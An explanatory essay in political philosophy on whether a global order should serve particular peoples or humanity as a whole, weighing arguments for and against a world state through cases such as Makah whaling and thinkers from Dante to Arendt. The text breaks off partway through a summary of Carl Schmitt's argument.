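# Whose values a global order should serve: particular peoples, humanity as a whole, and the case against a world state

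## Three questions about a global order, and the terms they need

Political philosophers have argued for centuries over whether all people should live under one government. They disagree about both what institutions the world should have and what those institutions are for. Some think that a global order, meaning the laws and bodies that bind the whole world, should answer to humanity as a whole. Others give moral weight to particular peoples, each with its own history and way of life, and fear that a world government would erase their differences or oppress them.

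A dispute over whaling shows where the two sides disagree. The Makah, a Native American people on the coast of Washington State, have a whaling tradition that goes back at least 1,500 years, according to *Makah Tribal Whale Hunt*, a history of the case by NOAA Fisheries, the US agency that manages marine life. They stopped whaling in the 1920s, after commercial hunting had greatly reduced the number of gray whales in the eastern North Pacific. The Treaty of Neah Bay, which they signed with the United States in 1855, protects their right to whale, but a later American law forbids killing marine mammals without a waiver. The Makah asked for a waiver in February 2005 and got it in June 2024, under a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that allows them to take up to 25 gray whales over ten years for ceremony and subsistence. The International Whaling Commission, whose member states agree on catch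 limits, has also set limits covering the Makah and the Native people of Chukotka in Russia since 1997, according to NOAA Fisheries.

Many people elsewhere think it is wrong to kill a whale for any purpose. Suppose the commission were a world authority with the power to forbid the hunt and send police to stop it, and the Makah and their critics both brought their cases to it. It would have to settle three questions that people often conflate when they argue about global order.

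One is whose interests count, and for how much. The authority might weigh a Makah hunter's interests exactly as it weighs those of anyone in Paris or Lagos. Or it might practise partiality, which means giving more weight to some people's interests because of one's relation to them. (Someone will also want to count the whale. The writers discussed below mostly define their principles for human beings and leave animals aside.)

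Another question is whose values set the rules. Weighing interests equally does not settle this, because somebody must still decide what counts as a harm and whether a ceremony can excuse it. In *Executief van de Moslims van België and Others v. Belgium* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered Flemish and Walloon decrees that forbid slaughtering animals without stunning them first. Muslims and Jews objected that the decrees made halal and kosher slaughter hard or impossible. The National (2024) reported that the judges accepted that the decrees interfered with religious freedom, but counted animal welfare as part of "public morals", a ground for limiting that freedom under European law, and found the interference proportionate. The court therefore considered the believers' interests, but decided the case by a morality they did not share on this point.

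The remaining question is who governs, meaning whether the Makah, the United States or the commission makes the final decision and has the power to enforce it. Answering this question does not settle the other two. A world authority could give every Makah person equal weight and still ban the hunt, because most of the people it counts find whaling abhorrent. It could also exempt the Makah under world law, so that one government ruled everybody while Makah values set the rule for Makah waters. Without a world authority, sovereign states could still sign a treaty that imposed a single moral code on every coast.

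### Peoples, states and humanity

A people is a group that persists over generations, shares institutions, language or history, and sees itself as one group. "Nation" is a near-synonym, which writers tend to prefer when the people claims a territory or a government of its own. A state is an organisation with supreme legal authority over a territory and its inhabitants, and the means to enforce it. Peoples and states need not match. The Kurds have no state, the Poles went without one for long periods, and the Makah share one with many other peoples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* cites the Kurds and the Poles to show that people think of a nation as one enduring thing even when no government embodies it. It adds that whether a group has an existence beyond its members depends partly on the facts and partly on how we see it.

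"Humanity" is a more difficult term because it has three senses. It can mean all human beings, about eight billion people. It can mean the worth each person has as a human being, as when we say that a torturer violates his victim's humanity. Or it can mean a supposed single agent with a will of its own, as in "humanity must choose its future". This last sense is by far the most demanding. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, hold that a group is an agent only if it can form beliefs and desires as a group, act on them, and keep them reasonably consistent. States and churches can meet these conditions, but it is much less clear whether the human race could.

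Some uses fall between these senses. Hartney, in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights* (1991), quotes the philosopher Virginia Held on "obligations to humanity collectively", including one to bring about its continued existence. Held treats humanity as one claimant, to which we owe something beyond what we owe each person. But a claimant need not be an agent, since we can owe things to an infant who cannot yet act on a plan.

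A world state, or world government, is one political authority over all people, with final legal power and control of organised force. Writers disagree about what else it must include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) sets out a full version from Richard Falk, a scholar of international law who does not want a world state: compulsory settlement of disputes under law, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with powers of enforcement, and some central leadership. Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, requires less. His world state has a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, but it could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone, and it need not abolish national armies. An objection to Falk's version may therefore not apply to Wendt's. A world state could also be a federation, a union whose members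 keep some powers that the centre cannot take away.

### Equal concern without a world government

The word "cosmopolitan" comes from the Greek for "citizen of the world", and it covers two doctrines. Moral cosmopolitanism is the view that every person has equal moral worth, whatever their people or state. Political cosmopolitanism is the view that all people should share political institutions, possibly including a world state.

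The philosopher Thomas Pogge gave moral cosmopolitanism its usual form, which Mikalsen (2019) restates in three parts. The ultimate units of concern are individual human beings, not groups; every living human being has this status equally; and everyone must recognise it, not just a person's compatriots. Charles Beitz, another leading cosmopolitan, thinks the view's force is clearest in what it excludes. In *Cosmopolitanism and Global Justice*, Beitz (2005) explains that a moral cosmopolitan may not treat a choice as justified merely because it can be justified to one group. Nor may a moral cosmopolitan appeal to the interests of a state or nation without defending those interests in terms of persons.

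The principle that borders make no difference to what a person is worth does not by itself imply that there should be a world state. Beitz writes that there is "no automatic inference" from the one kind of cosmopolitanism to the other. The moral principle requires us to include everybody, but it leaves open what a good life is, how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and whether there are things that nobody may do to a person even for a large benefit to others. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, and contractualists, who look for rules that could be justified to each person, both satisfy the principle, yet they might well design different global orders.

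Pogge's discussion in *Cosmopolitanism* helps identify the premise missing from the argument that moves from equal concern to a world state, which is that some world state would serve everyone's interests, counted equally, better than any alternative. This is partly a factual claim about how such a government would behave. If it would probably become a despotism or break down in civil war, equal concern for persons is itself a reason to oppose it. Pogge is impatient with the usual dismissals of the world state, many of which do little more than appeal to Kant, but he also rejects any unqualified commitment to one.

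This combination of views is common. John Rawls, the American theorist of justice, built his account of global order on peoples, and liberal critics such as Beitz and Pogge replied that it should start from persons. But they agree with him about the world state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Beitz, Pogge, Charles Jones, Kok-Chor Tan and Debra Satz among the liberals who reject a domestic state enlarged to cover the globe. Satz objects that sovereign states and an all-powerful centre are not the only options, since many arrangements lie between them. *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (Pogge, 1992) proposes one of these, a "vertical dispersal of sovereignty" that spreads authority and patriotic feeling over nested territorial units.

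Some theorists disagree. Dufek (2013) defends the thesis of his title in *Why strong moral cosmopolitanism requires a world-state*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William Scheuerman argues that some cosmopolitans propose global institutions with the core attributes of a state but avoid calling them one. Neither claim shows that moral cosmopolitanism in general requires a world state, because Dufek's concerns only a strong form of the doctrine and Scheuerman's only particular proposals. But both challenge anyone who wants global institutions to do a lot. A cosmopolitan who wants them to redistribute wealth on a large scale, for example, has to explain who will collect the money from states that refuse to pay.

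Moral cosmopolitanism rests on normative individualism, the view that only individuals matter in themselves and that groups matter for what they do for individuals. An individualist can still defend the Makah hunt by pointing to what Makah men and women would lose without it. She can even defend it as a right of the group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz derives such rights from interests that members share, which together can impose a duty on others even when no single member's interest would be enough to do so.

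Value collectivism is the view that a group can matter in itself, beyond what it does for its members. Miodrag Jovanović, a legal theorist who holds this view, applies it to national, ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, but not to business corporations or trade unions. Collectivists and individualists, who deny this view, can disagree about a case that Hartney takes from the philosopher Michael McDonald, in which minority children would do better in life by giving up their mother tongue, even though this might end the language community. If the children gain and no one else loses, an individualist has nothing to regret, but a collectivist may still think that something of value has been lost.

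### From Dante to the world federalists

The idea of world citizenship is older than the idea of a world state. Diogenes the Cynic called himself a citizen of the world in the fourth century BCE, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) finds no sign that he wanted a world government.

In *De Monarchia*, written early in the fourteenth century, the Italian poet Dante reasoned that all human beings share one purpose, the full development of the human intellect, and that they cannot achieve it without peace. Two rulers of equal rank will eventually quarrel, and only a third with authority over both can rightfully judge between them. Dante concluded that there must be one supreme judge above all other rulers, the universal monarch. He had explained in an earlier work, the *Convivio*, that such a ruler could be trusted because a man who already possesses everything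 has nothing left to covet. The monarch would let kings keep their kingdoms but hold them within their borders. The argument sounds odd today because it treats greed for territory as the main fault of rulers.

Anacharsis Cloots, a Prussian baron who joined the French Revolution, wanted to abolish the kingdoms altogether. In 1792 he published his plan for a universal republic, giving two arguments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The first extends the social contract, the theory that people have reason to accept a state because it gives them security. If that holds for the inhabitants of France, it holds for everyone, and separate states recreate between themselves the lawlessness that each was meant to end. The second starts from the revolutionary principle that sovereignty belongs to the people. Cloots held that sovereignty is indivisible, so the world can have only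 one sovereign, which must be the human race. The first argument depends only on human beings wanting to be safe, while the second depends on humanity in the third and most demanding sense, as a single body that can hold and exercise power.

Later plans did not always treat people as equals. In 1901 the novelist H. G. Wells foresaw a "New Republic" under Anglo-American dominance. Although he rejected racial theories, his world state still had a mission to civilise others. A politically united world could therefore still let some peoples rule the rest, so political cosmopolitanism does not entail moral cosmopolitanism either.

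The idea came closest to practical politics after 1945. The atomic bombs had persuaded many Americans, including Albert Einstein, that only a world government could prevent a third world war. The United World Federalists, an American group founded in 1947, called for turning the United Nations into a federation with the power to control armaments. In *The Anatomy of Peace*, the campaigner Emery Reves compared the nation-state to the Bastille. A US Senate subcommittee was still considering motions in favour of world federalism in 1950, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008).

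By then the campaign's prospects were poor. The same essay dates the decline to late 1946, when the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic weapons, failed and left both the United States and the Soviet Union free to keep building them. No state would trust its safety to a world government while others had, or might soon have, the bomb. Soviet leaders also attacked Western plans for federation as a cover for American capitalism. Within a few years, serious talk of a world state had largely stopped.

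When interest revived after the Cold War, most scholars preferred to speak of "global governance", meaning cooperation through treaties, agencies and networks of officials, with no single authority above them. Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American scholar of international law, recommended it as a looser and less threatening idea that does without coercion. The International Whaling Commission, for example, sets limits on whaling and leaves national governments to enforce them. The lack of coercion is also the standard complaint about global governance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Weiss, a scholar of the United Nations, calls the present voluntary bodies "so obviously inadequate" to global problems that he thinks the question of supranational institutions has to be reopened.

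### The objections from homogeneity and tyranny

Critics of the world state have called it impossible, unnecessary and undesirable. Those who call it undesirable mostly rely on two arguments. The homogeneity argument is that a world state would erase distinct cultures and ways of life, and the tyranny argument is that it would become a despotism that nobody could leave or defeat. The tyranny argument depends on exit, the ability to leave one government's reach for another's, which nobody would have if there were only one government.

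The homogeneity argument is mainly about whose values set the rules, and the tyranny argument is mainly about who governs. A state could be open to one objection but not the other. A world despot might let the Makah keep hunting whales as long as they paid their taxes and never organised against him, while a freely elected world parliament, with honest courts and a free press, might ban the hunt.

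## How belonging to a people can create moral claims

The homogeneity argument works only if something that matters is lost when a people disappears. Anyone who relies on it therefore has to explain how belonging to a people can matter morally. Philosophers have offered at least five explanations, and some of them would lose most of their force if a world state existed.

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler sets out the usual vocabulary in *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994). We have general duties to people simply because they are people, and special duties only to those with whom we have had significant dealings or stand in a significant relation. Promises create special duties, and many people think that belonging to the same family or nation does too. Scheffler calls duties that come from such membership associative duties.

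In 1793 the English radical William Godwin tested such duties by imagining a fire in which you can save either Archbishop Fénelon, a great public benefactor, or your own mother. Godwin chose the archbishop, asking what magic there was in the pronoun "my". Most readers since have chosen the mother. The case for favouring sixty million strangers who happen to hold the same passport is much less obvious.

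### States as lifeguards

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, begins by arguing that we treat compatriots better than foreigners in some ways and worse in others. Governments owe their citizens more help, but they may also impose burdens on them that they may not impose on foreigners. By the customary rules of international law, a state may conscript its citizens and tax them while they live abroad, but it may not do either to foreigners living abroad. It may dam a river inside its territory at the expense of citizens downstream, but not a river that flows into another country.

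One explanation would be that a nation is a club whose members accept burdens for their mutual benefit. Goodin rejects it because it would select members in a way that hardly anyone thinks is right. It would include guest workers who contribute for decades and exclude people born with severe disabilities, who may always receive more than they contribute.

Goodin's own explanation begins with duties that everyone has to everyone. Many of these duties are carried out better when one person is responsible. If a hundred bathers all swim out to a drowning man, they will get in each other's way and several may drown, so a lifeguard is appointed. Hospitals assign each patient a doctor for the same reason. Goodin thinks that borders serve the same purpose by matching each person to one protector. In his view, a government's duties to its citizens are "distributed general duties", whose moral force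 comes entirely from what human beings owe one another anyway.

Goodin's model makes the priority of compatriots conditional. When a refugee has no protector, or a government cannot or will not protect its people, all states together become responsible for protecting them. David Miller, a British political theorist, objected that the model puts the badly off in charge of the badly off. Goodin replied that this is a criticism of existing borders, and that his model supports it because a protector needs enough resources to do the job. He thinks responsibilities are now assigned so poorly that it is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong to put compatriots first.

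A more awkward objection is that, on this view, a very poor state ought to volunteer as a colony of a rich one. Goodin answers that this would follow only if its citizens had no strong interest in national autonomy and the colonial power really did look after them. That seems right, but his answer depends largely on the interest in autonomy, and some account of membership other than the lifeguard example has to explain why people have that interest.

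If a world government would protect people better than nearly two hundred separate states do, Goodin's premises support giving it the job, just as a beach can replace a bad lifeguard. The old states would have no grounds for complaint. The world government might well keep local branches, since a patient does better with one doctor than with all of them at once. Goodin allows that people may want to share an administration with others like themselves, but he treats this as a consideration about where to draw boundaries, and a world government could take it into account when drawing its provinces.

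### Relationships that matter in themselves

Many people feel that Goodin's account leaves out the relationship itself. Someone who visits a sick friend only because a fair division of labour has assigned him that friend has not understood friendship. Scheffler, Niko Kolodny and Miller broadly agree that some relationships are valuable in themselves, and that valuing such a relationship partly means seeing the other person's needs as giving you reasons that a stranger's needs do not. If membership of a people is a relationship of this kind, members have reason to be partial to one another. Seglow (2010) also grounds associative duties in the relationship between the people who owe them and the people to whom they are owed.

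In *On Nationality* (1995), David Miller argues that belonging to a nation can create special duties. He describes a nation as a community that its members inherit and carry on together. In later work he set three conditions for a relationship to support such duties. It must be valuable in itself, it must depend on the parties recognising duties to each other, and it must not be inherently unjust. The last condition excludes a ruling caste, however loyal its members are to one another.

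Kolodny, an American philosopher, looks for the source of partiality in what relationships consist of. Someone who helps you once deserves thanks, and a friend with whom you have exchanged help for thirty years deserves more of the same kind of response. Two people who merely have the same skin colour have no such history, so this idea doesn't support racial partiality. Compatriots are a harder case, because a Norwegian has never met most other Norwegians, yet they have been paying into one another's pensions for decades. Goodin notes that the best arguments for partiality concern personal attachments, which give a person a sense of who she is. He thinks these arguments apply weakly, if at all, to impersonal ties such as nationality.

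Scheffler himself formulated what he calls the distributive objection. Suppose Alice and Beth have formed a close group and Carla is outside it. Their bond is already a good that Carla lacks. If it also entitles each of them to the other's help ahead of Carla, they gain a second advantage over her, and if they were richer to begin with, the gap widens. Scheffler thinks associative duties really do conflict with equality, and he looks for a position that gives some weight to both. Some critics reply that there is no conflict, because a relationship creates duties only while it respects the just claims of outsiders. On their view, compatriots may favour each other only with what is rightfully theirs, which leaves open how much of a rich country's wealth that is.

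A relationship survives a change of government. The Poles remained Poles while they had no state, and they would presumably remain Poles under a world government. That government would then have to leave them room to favour one another, as governments now leave parents room to favour their children. This claim is lasting, but it is much weaker than a claim to sovereignty, since parents can favour their children without sovereign powers such as an army.

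### Culture and the options it supplies

Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, begin with "encompassing groups", whose culture covers many areas of life and shapes the tastes and opportunities of those who grow up in it. Members recognise one another as members and regard membership as an important part of who they are. Membership does not have to be earned, although being a good member, such as a good Irishman, may take work. The group is too large for all its members to know one another. Peoples usually fit this description, as do some religious groups and social classes, but the readers of novels do not.

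On this view, people's lives go well when they succeed in worthwhile pursuits and relationships, nearly all of which depend on a culture. A Makah boy who wants to become a harpooner needs a crew, and neighbours who know what a good hunt is. Harm to a culture therefore harms its members. If the culture decays or others persecute it, they have fewer options, and contempt for the group can also damage their self-respect.

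The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argued in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that people need a culture to be free. A free person needs options and some understanding of what they are worth, and a "societal culture", with its institutions and usually a shared language, provides both. Kymlicka compares leaving one's culture with taking a vow of poverty. Some people do it willingly, but others can still have a claim to their own culture, just as they can have a claim to more than bare subsistence. His argument supports protecting a culture's existence, but not preserving its character at a given moment. French-speaking Quebec, for example, gave up much of its Catholic way of life in the 1960s but continued to provide French speakers with options.

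Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, gave the best-known reply in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992). He agrees that people need cultural materials to make choices, but sees no reason why they must all come from one culture. His model is the novelist Salman Rushdie, who celebrated mixture and impurity. Waldron also imagines a San Franciscan of Irish descent who eats Chinese food, listens to Italian opera on Japanese equipment and practises Buddhist meditation. This man lives among fragments of many cultures but does not seem confused or unfree. Waldron also warns that communal loyalties can involve ancient hatreds of neighbours as well as traditions.

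Kymlicka replies that the San Franciscan has not left his culture, because English-speaking American society has absorbed the opera and the meditation and made them available to him. This is a good answer about San Francisco, but it weakens the cultural argument against a world state. If one society can offer so much variety, people might live well in a world with only a few societies, or just one. Waldron's argument does not address how hard it would be for people to get to such a world. Margalit and Raz describe changing one's culture as slow, painful and rarely a complete success. So the argument from culture gives the living a strong claim against losing the culture they depend on, but a much weaker claim that it should last for ever.

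Margalit and Raz's argument also supports less political independence than nationalists' use of it suggests. They deny that a people's self-government is valuable in itself, because members can take part in politics and fight for the group's interests within a multinational state. They defend a right to independence because groups without it are often persecuted or neglected, and because members are best placed to judge whether their group needs it. They think an impartial international tribunal would be a far better judge than the group itself, but they set this idea aside because nobody could reliably enforce its rulings. A world state could enforce them. If its judges were impartial, it would therefore remove one of their main reasons for letting peoples decide for themselves, without weakening peoples' interest in their cultures.

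### Living under the same laws

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel bases the claims of fellow citizens on government, not shared culture. In a 2005 essay, published in Spanish in *El problema de la justicia global* (Nagel 2015), he adopts an idea from Hobbes. A just order depends on very large numbers of people following the same rules, and even people of good will cannot do this reliably unless a central authority sets the rules and makes sure that others follow them too. Nagel concludes that economic and social justice can exist only under a sovereign.

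Nagel next argues that each citizen has a "dual role" in relation to the sovereign (quoted in Pomona College's course notes *Nagel on Global Justice*, 2018). She must obey the laws, and the state also imposes them in her name. Since this makes her partly responsible for the inequalities the laws produce, she can ask why she should accept the arbitrary ones. Nagel concludes that fellow citizens owe each other a kind of justice that they do not owe foreigners. *Coercion, Responsibility and the Scope of Justice* (Mráz, 2010), a thesis critical of Nagel, states his position as the claim that duties of egalitarian justice exist if and only if there is a coercive authority whose effects we can attribute to the people it coerces.

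Nagel thinks common humanity still requires the better off to help foreigners in extreme poverty, whatever we decide about justice. He cites figures from around 2000, when nearly a fifth of humanity lived on less than a dollar a day while people in rich economies averaged seventy-five dollars. This humanitarian duty depends on how badly off someone is in absolute terms, whereas justice, as he uses the word, also concerns gaps between people.

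Critics have pressed Nagel about borders. A government that turns back a migrant by force is certainly coercing her, so it seems she too could demand a justification. Class notes from Pomona College quote Nagel's reply that the state does not ask her to accept its laws, so it need only show that it respects her basic human rights. The notes also record a doubt from the class. If responsibility for the laws gives people a claim to equality, the subjects of a dictator should have a weaker claim than the citizens of a democracy, which seems backwards.

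Other critics accept the principle but dispute the facts. *Justice, authority, and the world order* holds that bodies such as the World Trade Organization already exercise authority of the relevant kind. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, argue that global rule-making can create duties that go beyond humanitarian aid even where full equality is not required. The example of the dictator is a stronger objection than either of these because it casts doubt on the link between making the laws and having a claim to equality.

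If Nagel is right, peoples as such have no special claims. A Kurd in Turkey owes socioeconomic justice to Turks but not to Kurds in Iraq. A world state would extend this duty to everyone, since all human beings would live under one set of laws imposed in their name. But Nagel sees no duty to create such a state. He compares it to marriage and parenthood, which bring obligations but which nobody has to enter. A citizen of a rich country who accepts his argument can see that founding a world state would give billions of poorer people a new claim on her wealth, and can conclude that she does them no injustice by staying out.

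### Whether a people matters in itself

Value collectivists start from the idea that we can have reason to preserve things other than persons for their own sake, such as a cathedral or a species of whale. They see a people, with its language and collective memory, as at least as good a candidate.

Margalit and Raz's view is hard to classify. They note that a group's interests can differ from those of its members. An American moon landing, for example, can raise the world's admiration for the United States without making any American better off. They conclude that a group's interests matter morally because of what the group does for individuals. Yet in a footnote they say that belonging to an encompassing group, and the group's prosperity, are valuable in themselves.

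Michael Hartney, whose 1991 paper on collective rights came up earlier, thinks much of the support for collective value comes from confusion. When people explain why communities matter, they usually describe what communities do for their members, which is an individualist reason. Some goods, such as festivals, take a group to produce but may still be good only for the people who enjoy them. The law can also give rights to a group, as it does to a company, without implying that the group has moral claims of its own. Hartney's points refute many bad arguments, but they don't answer someone who has made none of these mistakes and still regrets the death of a language whose speakers were glad to give it up.

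A test case helps isolate that regret. Imagine a people of 40,000 whom nobody persecutes or mocks, with good schools in their own language. Over three generations, every adult, fully informed and under no pressure, chooses to raise children in the language and customs of a larger neighbour. If eventually nobody belongs to the old people any more, has anyone been wronged?

When the adults of a people choose to adopt another culture and their old way of life ends, they have not been deprived, because they got what they chose. Their children have a full set of options from the new culture. The generations who would have continued the old way of life have not been deprived either, because they never existed. The ancestors may have hoped for something else, but a farmer's hope that his daughter will take over the farm does not bind her, and it is hard to see why a hope from three centuries ago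 should be more binding. Linguists and neighbours lose something interesting, but they had no right to it.

The only one left who could have been wronged is the people itself. If it is an agent in List and Pettit's sense, it forms its will through its members, who have all chosen to leave, so it has consented to its own end. If it is not an agent, it might still have moral claims, as an infant does. But we can wrong an infant because her life can go badly for her, and a people has no experiences apart from those of its members. So it seems nobody has been wronged.

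The test does not refute the collectivist, who can accept this and still regret the loss, but it limits what he can demand. A loss that wrongs nobody might justify paying for an archive or offering free classes, but it could hardly justify forcing the last few families to carry on. The legal scholar Madhavi Sunder describes a milder form of this danger in *Cultural Dissent*. She argues that legal measures to ensure a culture's survival often obstruct members trying to change its discriminatory or repressive norms.

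Families can also freely give up a language that they would all rather their people kept. Suppose that none wants to be the last one speaking it. Once a third of the families have switched, shops and employers follow, and then everyone else does. An individualist can object to this result as strongly as anyone, and can support language laws that the members vote for to prevent it. Real assimilation probably happens more often in this way, or under outright pressure, which may be why many people feel uneasy even about a case in which everyone prefers to switch.

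If collectivists are right, a world state would have to count the disappearance of a people as a loss, even if every individual were content. But collectivists need not oppose a world state on principle. Nation-states have often suppressed the languages of their minorities, and if a world government would preserve more peoples than nation-states do, collective value would be a reason to want one.

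### A fixed budget for rescue

The differences between these accounts are easiest to see when there is not enough money to help everybody. Suppose a storm strands 100 people on one side of a border and 500 on the other. The government on the first side has $10 million, and rescuing a compatriot costs $100,000 while rescuing a foreigner costs $20,000. It can save all the compatriots, all the foreigners, or some of each, but for each compatriot it saves, five foreigners die. If every life counts the same and nobody else will rescue either group, the government should spend the money on the foreigners.

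Goodin would first ask what the other government is doing. If it has boats and money, each government should look after its own people, and all 600 will live. If it has collapsed, the 500 become the responsibility of every state that could help. Four other states could save them for $2.5 million each, while the first government rescues its own 100. If those states refuse, the case for putting compatriots first largely disappears. Goodin thinks it is wrong for a state to press its citizens' claims strongly against people who have no protector.

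For those who think that relationships justify partiality, whether a government may save 100 compatriots rather than 500 foreigners depends on how strong that partiality is. Let *w* be the number of foreign lives that count for as much as one compatriot's life. Saving the compatriots is then worth 100*w* against 500, so the government may put them first only if *w* is greater than 5. Scheffler, Kolodny and Miller do not give a value for *w*. Many people would put it above 5 for their own mother, but for a stranger with the same passport it might be 2, in which case saving the foreigners is worth more, by 500 to 200. If a foreign rescue cost only $1,000, the same budget would save 10,000 foreigners, and *w* would have to exceed 100. A moderate partiality therefore favours compatriots only when the numbers are close.

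The argument from culture does not favour compatriots as such. If the 100 are the last fluent speakers of a language that thousands of others are trying to relearn, their deaths would be a great loss to those learners, which counts in favour of saving them. This would count equally in favour of saving the 500 foreigners if they were the last speakers. Value collectivism also favours whichever people is in danger, but it would count the loss even if no survivor missed the language, and a collectivist would have to say how many lives the language is worth.

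People stranded by a flood are in absolute need, so on Nagel's account rescuing them is a humanitarian duty that does not depend on sharing a state. Justice among citizens would forbid a government to save the rich end of its own coast and abandon the poor end. Such justice would matter more after the flood, when the government could rebuild schools in its poorer districts even though people across the border were poorer still, as long as they were not desperate. Under a world state, the money would belong to everyone on both coasts, and the people across the border could also demand a justification for spending it on those schools.

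## The charge that humanity is only an abstraction

Besides arguing for the worth of particular peoples, their defenders can argue that there is no such thing as humanity for a global order to serve. Critics who call humanity an abstraction have meant at least three different things. Some mean that everyone we meet is French, Russian or a member of some other people, never just a human being. Others mean that belonging to humanity protects no one, because rights have force only where a particular state upholds them. Still others mean that powerful states use the word as a weapon. These charges are independent, and they do not all threaten the same idea of humanity.

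### Frenchmen, Italians and Russians

The best-known denial that man exists is in Joseph de Maistre's *Considerations on France* (1797). Maistre, a Catholic magistrate from Savoy who loathed the French Revolution, complained that France's 1795 constitution was made for man, though "there is no such thing as man in the world". He said he had seen Frenchmen, Italians and Russians, and had learned from Montesquieu that one could even be Persian, but he had never met man.

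The French constitution of 1795 set up a Council of Five Hundred, a Council of Elders and five Directors. Maistre saw nothing in this that suited France in particular, and thought one might as well offer it to any human association from China to Geneva. For him, a constitution is the answer to the problem of finding the laws that suit a nation, given its population, customs, religion, geography, wealth, and good and bad qualities. In his view, the 1795 constitution was not even an attempt to solve this problem.

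Taken literally, Maistre's joke would make France an abstraction too, and even Brittany. The Frenchmen he had met were Bretons, Provençals and so on, many of whom spoke little French. He also relied on the idea he was mocking. The same chapter opens with a law that man can modify everything within his sphere but creates nothing, and goes on to rules that are supposed to hold for every nation, for instance that none can give itself liberty if it is not already free.

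The remaining claim, that institutions that work in one country may fail in another, is a respectable one about law. The Constitution of 1795 lasted only four years, until Napoleon's coup. Maistre was wrong about America, though, where he put the odds at a thousand to one against the Americans building their planned capital, calling it Washington and seating Congress there. His claim about law limits how detailed a common law can be, but it doesn't rule one out. A rule against torture depends much less on a nation's customs than a rule about how many councils it must have, and a world federation could let its members decide about councils for themselves.

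The German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder had taken a more careful view a generation earlier. In 1774 he wrote that each nation has its centre of happiness within itself, as every sphere has its centre of gravity. He held that human nature exists only in the forms that peoples give it. Language is his best example, since people always speak a particular language, such as German or Latvian. Herder thought that the language a person speaks also shapes how she thinks.

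Yet a baby born to Latvian speakers and raised by Germans learns German as easily as any other child. Humans share this capacity, even though we only ever see it in some particular form. Herder would have agreed. He rejected the division of mankind into races, and in the 1790s he wrote a series of letters on the advancement of humanity. By "humanity" he meant a shared potential for reason and fairness that each people develops in its own way. He was objecting to writers who measured every people by the standards of eighteenth-century Europe. If he was right, a world with a single culture would contain one very large people, and human nature would be no purer in it than in any other people.

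### Rights without a country

Edmund Burke, the British politician and writer, attacked the French Declaration of the Rights of Man in 1790 on more practical grounds. He thought it wiser to claim the "rights of an Englishman" than the rights of man, and to hold them as an "entailed inheritance", like an estate that passes down a family and that no single heir can sell. Rights held in this way are supported by courts, precedents and neighbours who expect people to have them, whereas the rights of man had only a proclamation behind them when Burke wrote.

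Hannah Arendt, a German Jewish political theorist who was stateless for years after fleeing the Nazis, thought that events had proved Burke right. Her evidence in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (Arendt, 1951) comes from the decades after the First World War, when millions of Europeans had no state that would acknowledge them. The revolutionaries of the eighteenth century had called the rights of man inalienable because they depended on no government. But no authority would protect the people who had no government. During the Second World War the stateless were worse off than enemy aliens, whose own governments still gave them some indirect protection through treaties.

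To test whether someone has fallen outside the law, Arendt asks whether he would gain by committing a crime. The police could jail or deport a stateless man merely for being in the country or trying to work there. If he stole something, he would get a lawyer and a trial, and he would be safe from arbitrary police power until his sentence ended. The test also applies to citizens whose status has come into doubt. When the American army ordered the internment of Japanese Americans on the West Coast, many had to sell their property for far too little. Arendt remarks that one who was already in jail would have stayed there, with a lawyer to look after his interests.

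The most terrible case is the Nazis' treatment of the Jews. The Nazis first took away their legal status, then forced them into ghettos and camps, and set up the means to murder them only after making sure that no country would claim them. Arendt wrote that "the world found nothing sacred in the abstract nakedness of being human."

This is strong evidence that a right needs an institution behind it, but it is poor evidence for Burke's alternative. German Jews had also inherited rights as Germans, and the German state cancelled them. Inheriting these rights protected them no better than the Declaration had, because their fellow heirs took the rights away. The system of nation-states had also helped to produce the stateless. Arendt points out that states had by then divided up the earth so completely that anyone expelled from one had nowhere else to go. She cites Israel as proof that people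 recover human rights only by gaining national ones, but she adds that its founding left another 700,000 to 800,000 people, the Arab refugees, stateless and without rights.

Arendt's own conclusion differs from Burke's. She thinks the stateless had lost their place in any community where their opinions and actions counted, and from this she infers a "right to have rights", which includes a right to belong to some organised community that judges people by what they do and say. This cannot be a right of Englishmen, because the people who most need it have no country. Everyone must hold it simply as a human being, so Arendt criticises the rights of man but ends up adding one. Roy Tsao, a political theorist who compares her with Hegel, reads her as holding that people become fully capable of acting only when they recognise one another's human rights through the institutions of a state. On that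 reading, states matter to her largely because they make human rights real.

It is harder to say who must honour the right. Arendt thought humanity itself should guarantee it but doubted this was possible, even under a world government. Article 15 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to a nationality but does not say which state has to grant it. Goodin would give the duty to all states together. In 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss Jewish refugees, and almost none of those countries offered to admit more.

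### War in the name of humanity

The classic statement of the charge of misuse is in *The Concept of the Political* (Schmitt, 2007), a translation of a text from 1932. Carl Schmitt was a German professor of law who joined the Nazi Party in May 1933. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial and helped to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence, until rivals pushed him out of his position of power in 1936. His argument about humanity has seven steps:

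1. A group is political if its members might have to fight and kill another group as their enemy. The quarrel can start over religion, class, language or anything else, so long as it becomes intense enough to divide people in this way.
2. A people exists politically only while it decides for itself who its enemy is. If it lets someone else decide, it becomes part of that other party's political system.
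3. A political unit therefore presupposes an enemy, and so at least one other unit. "The political world is a pluriverse, not a universe."
4. Humanity includes everyone, and an enemy does not stop being human. So humanity has no enemy, "at least not on this planet".
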